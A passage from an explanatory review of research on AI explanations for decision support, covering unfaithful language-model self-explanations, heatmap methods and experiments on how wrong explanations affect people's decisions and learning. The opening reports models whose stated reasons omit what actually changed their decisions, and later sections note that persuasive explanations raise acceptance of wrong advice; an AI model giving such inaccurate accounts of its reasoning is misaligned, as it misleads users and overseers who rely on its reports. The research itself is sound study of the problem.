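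Newer models have the same problem, though the evidence does not give a comparable rate. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the cases it gave to GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some edits substantially changed the models' decisions without appearing in their explanations.

Testing each explanation by experiment is possible but slow. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI agent finds odd behaviour in another model and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

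Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal signals. An AI that used these tools predicted the effect of an edit no better than one that read only the conversation. The tools often detected both the behaviour and its cause, but almost never identified the causal link between them.

### Why heatmaps disagree

Like explanations in text, feature highlighting can mislead. The software calculates the scores from the model's behaviour, but they only approximate it. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example with some words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then finds the weighted sum that best matches those outputs and uses the weights as scores. SHAP averages how much the output changes when a word is added to different combinations of the other words. Both methods give each word a single score, even if its effect depends on the words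 around it.

Take the phrase "not bad", with these invented outputs from a model that judges reviews:

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

One way to score the words is to delete each in turn from the full phrase. Without "not", the probability falls by 0.7, and without "bad" it falls by 0.4, so a heatmap would highlight both. SHAP averages the effect of adding each word first and adding it second:

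- "not": (−0.1 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.3
- "bad": (−0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0

This heatmap would highlight only "not". Both calculations are correct, but they summarise the same model in different ways. A user who sees only one heatmap cannot know that the other would look different. Baer and colleagues point out that methods also disagree like this in practice, and that a heatmap's quality can vary from case to case.

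Researchers try to settle the matter with deletion tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two common ones:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability without the highlighted parts

sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the highlighted parts

A good heatmap has high comprehensiveness, because the model's prediction depends on the highlighted parts, and a sufficiency near zero, because those parts alone are enough to produce it. If a heatmap highlights only "not", its comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is good, but its sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is poor.

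The main weakness of both tests is that deletion creates inputs unlike the model's training data. If software covers a warbler's belly with a grey square, the model's answer may change because the belly mattered or because the training photos had no grey squares. Baer and colleagues report that results can depend on how the software removes the features. Deletion can also miss features that matter. If a review says both "superb" and "masterpiece", either word may be enough to produce the model's answer, so deleting only one changes nothing.

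Language models make the tests even harder. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model may still give the same answer about a review after every word that expresses an opinion is removed, or change its answer because a comma is missing. The same input can also produce different answers on different runs.

Nobody has a general error rate for heatmaps, because calculating one would require knowing the correct heatmap for a real model. Researchers can train a model on artificial data in which they have planted the deciding pattern, and check whether the heatmap covers it. But the model may have learned another pattern that works just as well, and the test would then mark a faithful heatmap as wrong.

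### Convincing or faithful

Because faithfulness is hard to measure, many researchers check an explanation's plausibility instead. They may ask users how convincing it looks, or compare the software's highlights with those people drew. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review in which 68 of 181 papers with quantitative tests used plausibility, more than any other criterion.

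The paper argues against this practice. People's highlights show how people decide, but a model may work differently. A method chosen for its plausibility can therefore hide a model's bad reasons, just as a relevance filter can. The paper also cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 47 law students, in which misleading explanations increased trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

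Plausible explanations can also make wrong advice harder to catch. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its explanations look plausible in 60 of those 80 cases but in only 5 of the 20 in which it is wrong. A user who sees a plausible explanation can then be 92% sure that the advice is right (60 ÷ 65). Now suppose designers improve the wording, so that the explanations look plausible in 76 of the 80 right cases and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. More explanations look plausible (93% rather than 65%), but a user who sees one can now be only 82% sure of the advice (76 ÷ 93), barely more than the 80% they could have assumed without reading the explanation.

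There is some evidence of this conflict between plausibility and faithfulness in language models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models were better at this. One prompting method produced smaller edits that were closer to what people considered important, but these edits were less faithful, meaning they changed the model's decision less often.

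An explanation can become more faithful and more helpful at the same time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two systems that use highlighted parts of the input to guide the text of an explanation. The text scored higher on the paper's tests of faithfulness, and people generally rated it more helpful and less repetitive.

Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that faithfulness is not enough either, since people cannot act on an explanation that is too technical for them. They want researchers to test whether explanations help people make better decisions, but not as a substitute for faithfulness, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. They also argue that plausibility depends on the reader. Medical terms may impress a patient in an explanation that a doctor would recognise as nonsense.

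For decision support, a language model's explanation may be better treated as an argument to examine than as a report of how the model reached its answer. As Fok and Weld argue about proofs, this can work for a single decision if a doctor can check each claim against the patient's records. But the doctor still has to find any false claims herself, so the value of this approach depends on what people do when the advice is right but the argument for it is wrong.

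## What wrong explanations do to decisions

The first experiments on wrong explanations mostly measured trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people decide whether tweets were fit to publish, with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. They also varied how faithful its explanations were. Accuracy affected trust more than faithfulness did. With the most accurate classifier, trust ratings averaged 2.7 whether faithfulness was high or low. Lakkaraju and Bastani's 2020 experiment with law students, described in the last section, also measured trust.

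But trust predicts only part of what people do with advice. The bird study by Morrison and colleagues measured the decisions people made when correct and incorrect advice each came with either a correct or an incorrect explanation.

### Twelve birds each

Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and an online panel. A short test on six birds separated them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. About half saw text explanations and the rest saw three similar photos.

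Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's advice. They had to open the explanation before they could continue, and they never learned whether they were right. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and right or wrong explanation. In each set of three, one explanation was assertive ("definitely"), one was cautious ("might be") and one was neutral.

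As before, a "wrong" explanation is one that does not match the species the AI named, so the study cannot show how unfaithful explanations affect decisions when they match the advice.

| | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, text | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photos | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, text | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photos | 8% | 43% |

The AI identified half the birds correctly. Non-experts could name hardly any species on their own, so nearly all their right answers came from the AI. When the explanations were right, the non-experts scored 49% with either text or photos, about what they would have got by copying all the AI's advice. When the explanations were wrong, they scored 43% with text and 37% with photos.

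### Rejecting right advice

Wrong photos made people less likely to adopt right advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI's advice was right. Among non-experts, it was 0.26 lower with wrong photos than with right ones (p = 0.01), or about one fewer correction for every four such answers. The drop for experts was 0.16, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.10).

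With text, the difference for non-experts was only 0.03 and could easily be due to chance. A separate regression found that the explanation's correctness affected non-experts more than experts in both formats, but for text this is hard to reconcile with such a small difference. The evidence that right explanations help people accept right advice therefore comes mainly from the photos.

The non-experts' caution was understandable. Someone who can't name a Nashville Warbler can still see that a bunting, a chat and a redstart look different from one another and from the one being identified, but can't tell that the AI has identified the bird correctly.

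### Holding out against wrong advice

When the AI was wrong, however, wrong photos improved accuracy. Experts who had started with the right answer kept it in 57% of cases when the photos were wrong and 29% when the photos were right, a measure called relative self-reliance (RSR). One passage in the paper has this reversed, with right explanations helping people override wrong advice, but the paper's regression matches the percentages. With text explanations, the difference was 0.09 in the other direction and was not significant.

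The low figure for right photos is unsurprising, because a "right" explanation of wrong advice supports the mistake. An expert who first answered "Tennessee Warbler" might have to reject the AI's advice despite seeing three photos of Orange-crowned Warblers, which look much like Tennessee Warblers.

It is less clear why wrong photos helped. The paper gives two descriptions of nine of the ten wrong photo sets that came with right advice and four of the ten that came with wrong advice. According to its discussion, these sets mixed several species, which made people doubt the AI. According to a footnote, the photos did not match the bird that people were trying to identify. If the footnote is correct, the photos did match the bird in the other six sets that came with wrong advice, and experts who resisted the AI in those cases may have been looking at three pictures of the right species.

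We can conclude very little from non-experts' RSR because they were right on their own for only 21 of 336 birds in the text group and 25 of 300 in the photo group. Since the AI was wrong about half the birds, each group probably received wrong advice on only about a dozen birds they had got right.

### Deception of reliance

Morrison and colleagues combine the two effects in a measure they call deception of reliance. It starts with two differences:

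D(RAIR) = RAIR with right explanations − RAIR with wrong explanations

D(RSR) = RSR with right explanations − RSR with wrong explanations

A positive difference means that people did better with right explanations, and a negative one means that they did better with wrong explanations. The overall measure treats the two differences as the sides of a right-angled triangle and takes the length of the longest side:

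deception of reliance = √(D(RAIR)² + D(RSR)²)

For experts who saw photos, D(RAIR) was 0.16 and D(RSR) was 0.29 − 0.57 = −0.28, which gives an overall figure of √(0.16² + (−0.28)²), or about 0.32. The overall figure was 0.26 for non-experts who saw photos, 0.11 for experts who saw text and 0.06 for non-experts who saw text.

The measure summarises how much people's reliance changed with the explanation's correctness, but "deception" is a misleading name for it. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the experts' 0.32 combines a harm from wrong photos with a larger benefit from them. A group that lost 0.16 on one ratio and 0.28 on the other would get the same score. The measure also can't fall below zero, so chance differences alone will usually produce a positive score, and they may fully account for the two text scores.

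A more useful question is how many right answers wrong photos would cost. This depends on how many cases each ratio applies to. In the notation of the first section, CA is the number of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, and IA is the number with a right first answer and wrong advice. For experts who see wrong photos instead of right ones,

change in right answers = 0.28 × IA − 0.16 × CA

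These experts were right about 46% of the birds alone. Suppose they do equally well on the birds that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. The result for 100 birds is then:

| AI's accuracy | CA | IA | Corrections lost | Right answers saved | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the study | 27 | 23 | 4.3 | 6.4 | +2 |
| 86%, as on the photos the researchers started from | 47 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.8 | −6 |

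In the study, then, wrong photos may have done experts slightly more good than harm. With an AI that is right more than about 60% of the time, the same reactions would make them less accurate. (The calculation leaves out birds on which the first answer and the advice were both wrong, where photos of the right species could also have helped.)

### What the bird study can support

Experts with the AI scored five to seven percentage points above the AI's 50%, which counts as complementary performance. But the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 50% in advance. Suppose the AI had been right 86% of the time and the experts had reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the study. To beat the AI, they would have needed to be right on at least 97% of the birds it got right. That seems unachievable for people whose first answer is wrong about half the time.

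A bigger difficulty is that the right and wrong explanations came with different birds. The software produced one set of photos and one text for each bird, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong, so they never showed the same bird with a right explanation to some people and a wrong one to others. The software may tend to find mismatched photos when a bird is in an odd pose or poor light, and people may trust their own judgement less, or the AI less, in those cases. Varying the birds between participants reduces the influence of any single bird, but there were only ten birds for each combination.

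The main results are also based on little data. Each of the experts' two RSR figures comes from roughly 58 decisions by 42 people. Everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation, so the study cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

Tone had no detectable effect on either ratio, with text or with photos. In their work on breast images, however, Calisto and colleagues found that clinicians benefited from a tone matched to their experience. Each birder saw only one explanation per tone in each combination, so the study could have missed a small effect.

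When asked about tone, 31 participants wanted it to match the AI's confidence in the answer, while ten wanted it to depend on their own confidence or knowledge. One asked for cautious wording whenever a description would fit many birds, such as "brown wings". This is sensible because a vague description can be true without giving a reason to choose one species over another.

### A second paper on the same birders

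Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) return to the subject in *Imperfections of XAI*, asking whether the effect of a wrong explanation depends on a person's cognitive style. People with a verbal style say they prefer to learn from words, and those with a visual style from pictures.

The second paper is almost certainly a further analysis of the first experiment, because the number of participants, group sizes, average test scores and deception figures are identical in both. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence about wrong explanations.

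In the new analysis, the correctness of the explanation had no significant overall effect on how accurate people were with the AI. This fits the calculation above, in which losses on right advice and gains on wrong advice roughly cancel out when the AI is right half the time. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that wrong explanations make no difference.

The researchers measured style by having participants rate ten statements for each type, then split the participants at the median. People with a verbal style did better with text, and people without one did better with photos. The evidence is modest, with p = 0.044 for accuracy and p = 0.081 for RSR in a study that tested 18 hypotheses.

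The paper also reports that wrong text explanations reduced accuracy most among people with a verbal style. Their accuracy was 63.5% with right text and 51.0% with wrong text, while people with a visual style went from 50.0% to 44.1%. However, the main statistical tests found no significant evidence that style changed the effect of a wrong explanation. The percentages would fit a verbal group of only 16 people. At least one of the figures must be wrong, because the paper gives 60.7% for the experts in that group and 50% for the non-experts, and no weighted average of those two figures can be 63.5%.

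Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles are a sound concept. On this evidence, a designer would have little reason to give people a cognitive-style questionnaire.

### Right answers with bad reasons

In the bird study, wrong photos often contradicted the advice. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that gave a bad reason for correct advice. In one puzzle, the task was to find the odd one out in a list of words. The AI correctly chose "flowers", but explained that the other words were all colours, when the relevant point was that they were all names of flowers.

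Twenty-two master's students in artificial intelligence solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. It gave an answer and a short explanation before the students chose from four options.

| | Right explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 7 puzzles | 6 puzzles |
| Wrong advice | None | 6 puzzles |

The students were significantly less accurate when correct advice came with a misleading explanation (p < 0.001). The effect was large. A random score from the puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than a random score from those with misleading ones about 79% of the time. Misleading explanations hurt the lowest-scoring quarter of students more than the highest-scoring quarter (p = 0.04), much as wrong photos hurt non-expert birders more than experts.

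As in the bird study, the misleading explanations came with different items from the other explanations. A parallel study of the same puzzles by Cabitza and colleagues suggested that the ones with misleading explanations were easier, so difficulty probably does not explain the drop. The order of the puzzles might explain some of it. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the AI's 13 right answers at the start. The last ten puzzles therefore included all six pieces of wrong advice, and students may have grown suspicious by then. If many of the misleading explanations for right advice also came late, general suspicion of the AI would have lowered accuracy on those puzzles.

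Cabitza and colleagues call the result the "XAI halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes people wary of the AI and leads them to discard good advice. But they also argue that the students did not notice anything wrong. The students' confidence in their answers was not significantly lower after misleading explanations (p = 0.086), and the paper describes them as satisfied with the explanation and unaware of whether the advice was correct.

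These two accounts do not fit together well. A student who was satisfied with the explanation would presumably have accepted the AI's advice, which was correct. To get the puzzle wrong, she had to choose a different answer. She may have spotted the bad reason, rejected the advice and felt quite sure of her own answer, which would leave her confidence unchanged. In another analysis in the paper, people stayed closer to their initial decisions when the explanation was misleading, which supports this reading. Researchers would need to ask people what they thought of each explanation to settle the matter.

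Other research suggests that people can fail to notice when an explanation is empty. Cabitza and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted "placebic" explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no relevant information, about as much as real ones. However, an empty explanation may be harder to spot than a false one, because it gives the reader nothing to disagree with.

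The study involved 22 students and 19 puzzles, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. It is still useful alongside the bird study because it suggests that even an explanation that supports correct advice can undermine that advice.

### Doctors reading chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with the most decisions of the three, and the only one that compared wrong explanations with no explanation. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

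Every participant read 20 X-rays with each of four kinds of support: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with text, and advice with both. The researchers told participants that each kind came from a different AI, though all four used the same model. The researchers spread the X-rays evenly across the four kinds to compare how people read the same images with and without an explanation.

Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained, so an explanation can be right about the X-ray even when the advice is wrong. For example, the AI might wrongly suggest pneumonia but correctly point to a cloudy patch that pneumonia could have caused. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations at the middle rating, so "right" and "wrong" here mean better or worse than the typical explanation in the study.

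They give each combination a name:

| | Better explanation | Worse explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

In one confusing case, the AI correctly identified aspiration (food or liquid in the lungs) but explained it badly, and people did worse than they did with no explanation. In one misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation led people to agree with it.

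Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. As with the birds, the average hid effects in opposite directions. The next table gives the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with advice alone. The first two figures in the top row are derived from differences the paper reports between the formats.

| | Text | Heatmap | Both |
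|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing and revealing cases | −0.8 | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Misleading and confusing cases | No clear change | −4.9 | −3.9 |

People did best with text and a heatmap together, provided the explanation was good when the advice was right and poor when the advice was wrong. This gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, although some other effects did not. Its exact size is uncertain because the paper reports 6.3 points in one place and 4.3 in another. The 3.9-point loss in the other cases was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

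Taken at face value, these estimates mean that showing both would improve accuracy overall if at least 38% to 48% of cases were convincing or revealing. That threshold is low, but to find out whether a system meets it, a developer must have experts rate the explanations separately from the advice, not just test the AI's accuracy.

People agreed with the AI more often when they had only a text explanation (67.3% of cases) than with the other kinds of support (63.8% on average). When the advice was wrong, people with only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with text and a heatmap together. The problem was worst when the text was mostly correct about the X-ray, which made people about ten points more likely to accept wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

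When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, the same readiness to agree helped people who saw text, who were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw a heatmap.

Even so, participants on average ranked text first by preference among the four kinds of support and heatmaps last, slightly below no explanation. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. As in the meal experiment, people preferred a design that did little to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

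Doctors spent longer on each X-ray when they had more to read, from 36.0 seconds with advice alone to 43.1 seconds with both explanations. But they spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, which suggests that they didn't regularly stop to puzzle over the poor ones.

The radiologists whose judgments set the correct answers agreed only moderately about which findings were present (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50), so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been defensible. The researchers left out the X-rays on which one radiologist saw a definite finding and another saw none.

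### Errors in text and errors in pictures

In both the bird and X-ray studies, people's decisions depended more on whether the pictures were correct than on whether the text was. One reason may be that faults are easier to see in pictures. People can notice at a glance that three birds look different or that a heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, but they need to know the species already to notice that a Cerulean Warbler should not have a grey head. The text in the bird study was also so short and general that a description with one wrong marking could still look plausible otherwise.

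But neither study compared the formats on the same error. Morrison and colleagues warn against ranking their two formats, because the photos and the text gave different information and were wrong in different ways. A mostly correct sentence with one false detail is also a smaller error than a set of photos in which at least two show the wrong species.

Showing both text and visual explanations may help because people can compare them. If the text mentions fluid in the left lung and the heatmap highlights the right one, a doctor has a reason to look again even without knowing the answer. In their paper on tutors, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to question the AI when text and visual explanations conflicted. When both were wrong, together they could mislead people more strongly. Comparing the two therefore exposes an error only if they do not share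 it, and in the X-ray study both came from the same model.

Text from newer language models is longer and more fluent than the sentences in these experiments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared an AI's prediction alone with three kinds of explanation written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they had explanations, but much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. They took longest over the most persuasive version, so haste does not seem to explain why they accepted the mistakes. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment concerned how persuasive the explanations were, but it suggests that better writing could make it even harder for readers to use a faulty reason as a clue that the AI is wrong.

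The effect of a format also depends on who reads it. Text explanations misled newcomers to AI in the student-dropout experiment, but Spillner and colleagues found that people with experience of AI handled them fairly well. These participants switched to the AI's answer in 51.1% of cases when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. Bar charts misled the experienced group more often than any other format, and the group accepted 59.0% of the wrong advice that came with one.

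## What wrong explanations do to understanding and learning

A birder who accepts an AI's correct identification gets that bird right even if the explanation is wrong. But she may misidentify birds later, when she relies on what the explanation taught her without the AI to help. She may also form a wrong idea of how the AI works and trust it with birds it cannot identify.

An explanation can help with one of these and not the other. Suppose again that a model identifies Magnolia Warblers by the spruce branches behind them:

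| Explanation | Does it help her identify warblers? | Does it help her predict the AI's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The spruce branch (faithful) | No | Yes |
| The yellow belly, black stripes and grey head (true of the bird, but unfaithful) | Yes | No, she won't expect the AI to be wrong about other birds in spruces |

Designers often assume that people learn a task from explanations, and developers assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the AI better. Researchers need different experiments to test the two assumptions.

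### Learning to recognise buildings

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what people learn about a task. The researchers asked 160 people to classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone read a description of each style, then classified six buildings alone, 12 more in one of four randomly assigned groups of 40, and another six alone. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4o that was always right. Of those three, one got no explanations, one got right explanations and one got wrong explanations.

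The explanations were up to three sentences long. The wrong ones mentioned things visible in the photo but described a different style from the one the AI had named, so they were false and inconsistent with the advice. Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the text with the style descriptions, which they could open with a click, but not by looking harder at the building.

In the building experiment, the researchers drew every group's buildings from the same set of photos. This makes the comparison fairer than in the bird experiment, where right and wrong explanations came with different birds.

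| | Right before | Right with support | Right afterwards, alone | Change from before to afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice with right explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

(The first column follows from the other figures. Guessing would give 33%.)

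While using the AI, people given wrong explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than people given right ones (p = 0.021). Since the advice was always right, those with wrong explanations must have rejected it more often. They did about as well as people who saw only the advice, and they trusted the AI almost as much as people with right explanations did (47.1% on the trust scale, compared with 48.8%).

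### The claimed misinformation effect

Psychologists call it the "misinformation effect" when false information distorts people's memory of an event. Spitzer and colleagues argue that wrong explanations have a similar effect and impair people's ability to do the task later without help. Their accuracy data give little support for this.

In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen right ones. The paper's corrected p-value for this difference is 0.085, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The correction seems to cover only two of the three comparisons made, and correcting for all three would give about 0.13. The group with wrong explanations was already 6.7 points behind before anyone had seen the AI, so it improved by only 2.5 points less than the group with right explanations. That is about a seventh of one building on a six-building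 test. The paper's comparison of these improvements found no significant difference (p = 0.971).

People who had seen wrong explanations scored 2.1 points lower than those who had seen only the advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out real harm, since the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points lower to 9 points higher.

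People given wrong explanations scored 12 points higher than people who never had AI help. The difference was significant in a regression that adjusted for factors such as task load and trust in the AI (p = 0.025), but the paper's comparison of improvements is less clear (p = 0.061). They therefore probably learned something, though perhaps less than they could have.

In a preprint, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) called a p-value of 0.085 significant and said it supported their first hypothesis, that wrong explanations reduce people's skill. In the published version, they accept that the final test does not support this hypothesis, but the abstract still reports impaired skill.

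The paper also points to the drop in accuracy when people lost the AI. The drop was largest for people given wrong explanations, at 22.7 points, but almost as large for people who had seen only the advice, at 22.5. Most of it probably reflects the loss of an AI that was always right. Someone who copied every answer and learned nothing would fall from 100% to her starting accuracy without losing any skill.

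The evidence is better for a different kind of harm. At the end of the study, participants described and explained each style in their own words, and a language model graded the answers:

| | Reasoning score | Difference from the wrong-explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 57.2% | 2.6 points (p = 0.241) |
| Advice only | 62.4% | 7.8 points (p = 0.046) |
| Advice with right explanations | 60.0% | 5.4 points (p = 0.104) |
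| Advice with wrong explanations | 54.6% | – |

Wrong explanations may therefore have left people able to recognise a style but with worse reasons for their answers. That would matter to an architecture student in an oral exam or a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. But the result is only just significant, and the researchers did not measure reasoning at the start, so the groups may have differed already. Correct explanations also did not raise the score above advice alone.

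The study took about 15 minutes, and each person saw either only right explanations or only wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues point out that real systems mix the two, which might make the wrong explanations easier or harder to spot.

### How much people learn from the answers alone

People shown wrong explanations probably improved because each photo also came with the right answer. They could learn about architecture from the twelve correctly labelled buildings, regardless of the explanations.

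He, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Tool and Trainer?* that people can learn from an AI that explains very little. In two experiments, 576 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT images. They attended a lecture and then a workshop on ten cases, with or without AI. In the first experiment, the AI outlined the suspicious spot, gave the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the spot's volume and composition. Trainees who had used the AI in the workshop later diagnosed 71.0% of new cases correctly without it, while those who had trained without AI diagnosed 67.8% correctly (p = 0.034).

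In the second experiment, the workshop AI gave only the outline and the probability. Participants' later accuracy without AI help was still higher than after the ordinary workshop, at 82.4% compared with 77.8% (p = 0.015). The paper suggests that leaving out the features weakened the benefit, but the gain in percentage points was larger than in the first experiment. Because the two experiments had different participants and scored different sets of cases, comparing them does not establish how much the features contributed.

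Another group in the second experiment had full AI support for its first 15 diagnoses and none for the next 15. It got 87.7% of the later cases right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had AI. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 cases, so people can learn from advice that is sometimes wrong.

Learning from the same AI may also lead people to make the same mistakes. In the first experiment, He and colleagues calculated how accurate groups of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. Groups from the AI workshop would reach 73.3%, which is 6.4 points below the 79.7% they would reach if their errors were independent. The shortfall was slightly smaller for groups from the ordinary workshop, at 5.1 points. If an AI taught everyone the same false reason, a second opinion from a colleague would offer less protection.

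Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested directly whether explanations add anything to a right answer. They taught 400 adults to write equations for fencing problems, such as a rectangular yard with a gate. After each of three practice problems, participants got one of four kinds of feedback:

- the right answer
- the right answer with a general explanation
- the right answer with a general explanation and, if they had made a mistake, a language model's explanation of it
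- a chat in which a language model asked questions to guide them to the answer

Neither kind of explanation reliably improved test scores more than showing the right answer alone, but the three groups that got more than the answer rated their feedback as more helpful. On problems like the ones they had practised, people who had the guided chat scored 9 points higher than people who got explanations (p = 0.048), but they spent nearly twice as long practising. They did no better on the two other kinds of problem in the test.

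This weakens the assumption that people learn from explanations, even correct ones. The content of an explanation may still matter. In the exercise experiment, people learned more from contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's answer with one that people are likely to give, than from conventional ones. But Asher and colleagues found no benefit from explaining each person's actual mistake, so fitting an explanation to the learner does not always help.

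### When the answer cannot correct the explanation

False information is more dangerous when it comes without the right answer. *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* describes a study of an online science course with a chatbot that sometimes gave false facts. Most learners struggled to spot these errors, even with reading materials and internet access. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

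Stevens News, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports that learners whose chatbot made errors had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one, despite a small bonus for doing so. Their accuracy on practice problems was between 25% and 30% when they encountered errors, and much higher in a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so it lacked some of the controls of a full experiment. The chatbot's errors were also in the material people were trying to learn, whereas the people classifying buildings always had a correct label to learn from.

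Right answers do not always teach people either. In experiments on arithmetic and reading, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. According to He and colleagues, the decline was concentrated among people who had obtained direct solutions.

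He and colleagues suggest that people learn more when they can still see the case and have to make the final judgement themselves, as they did with the CT scans. People could also see the buildings in full. The suggestion could explain why skill rose in some experiments and fell in others, but the tasks differed in many other ways. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that results like these, measured soon after people use AI, are not enough to show a lasting loss of skill.

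### Predicting what the AI will do

To measure whether people understand an AI, researchers often use forward simulation. A participant sees an input and its explanation, and predicts the AI's output. The researchers hide the output during the test, since she could otherwise just copy it. Her score is the share of her predictions that match:

forward simulation accuracy = predictions that match the AI's output ÷ all predictions

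When people are asked to predict an AI's output, the correct answer is whatever the AI outputs, even if the AI is wrong. If a model calls every small yellow bird in a spruce a Magnolia Warbler, someone who understands the model will predict "Magnolia Warbler" for a Nashville Warbler in a spruce. Her prediction is scored as correct, even though it would be wrong as an identification of the bird.

Most experiments on decision support give people little chance to learn how an AI behaves. In the studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined, a typical participant had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Baer and colleagues gave their 200 participants a practice stage. Each person saw 20 curves, predicted whether a simulated AI would put each in Class A or Class B, and then saw the AI's answer. The test used another 20 curves and did not show the AI's answers.

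The AI followed a simple rule based on one stretch of each curve. An added peak there meant Class A, and an added dip meant Class B. The rest of the curve varied randomly and had peaks and dips of similar size, so people could not easily find the deciding stretch without the heatmap, which highlighted it. Unlike with birds, nobody could use what they already knew to make up for a bad explanation.

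Each group saw heatmaps with a different level of correctness. In the most correct heatmaps, the researchers centred the highlight on the deciding stretch, which was 30 points long on a curve of 200 points. In the others, they shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. At 70%, for example, 9 of the 30 highlighted points were in the wrong place. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so people could not see that some were less faithful to the AI.

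| Highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two least correct kinds of heatmap did little better than chance.

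### A threshold or a floor

Baer and colleagues treated a 10-point drop in accuracy, or two more mistakes in 20 predictions, as large enough to matter. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a drop that large.

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, by 14.6 and 16.5 points. Between 70% and 55% it fell by 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, so moving 15% of the highlight may do no harm, or it may do enough harm to matter.

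Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. On this account, people can tolerate small errors in a heatmap, but beyond some point they can no longer work out the rule, and further errors make little difference.

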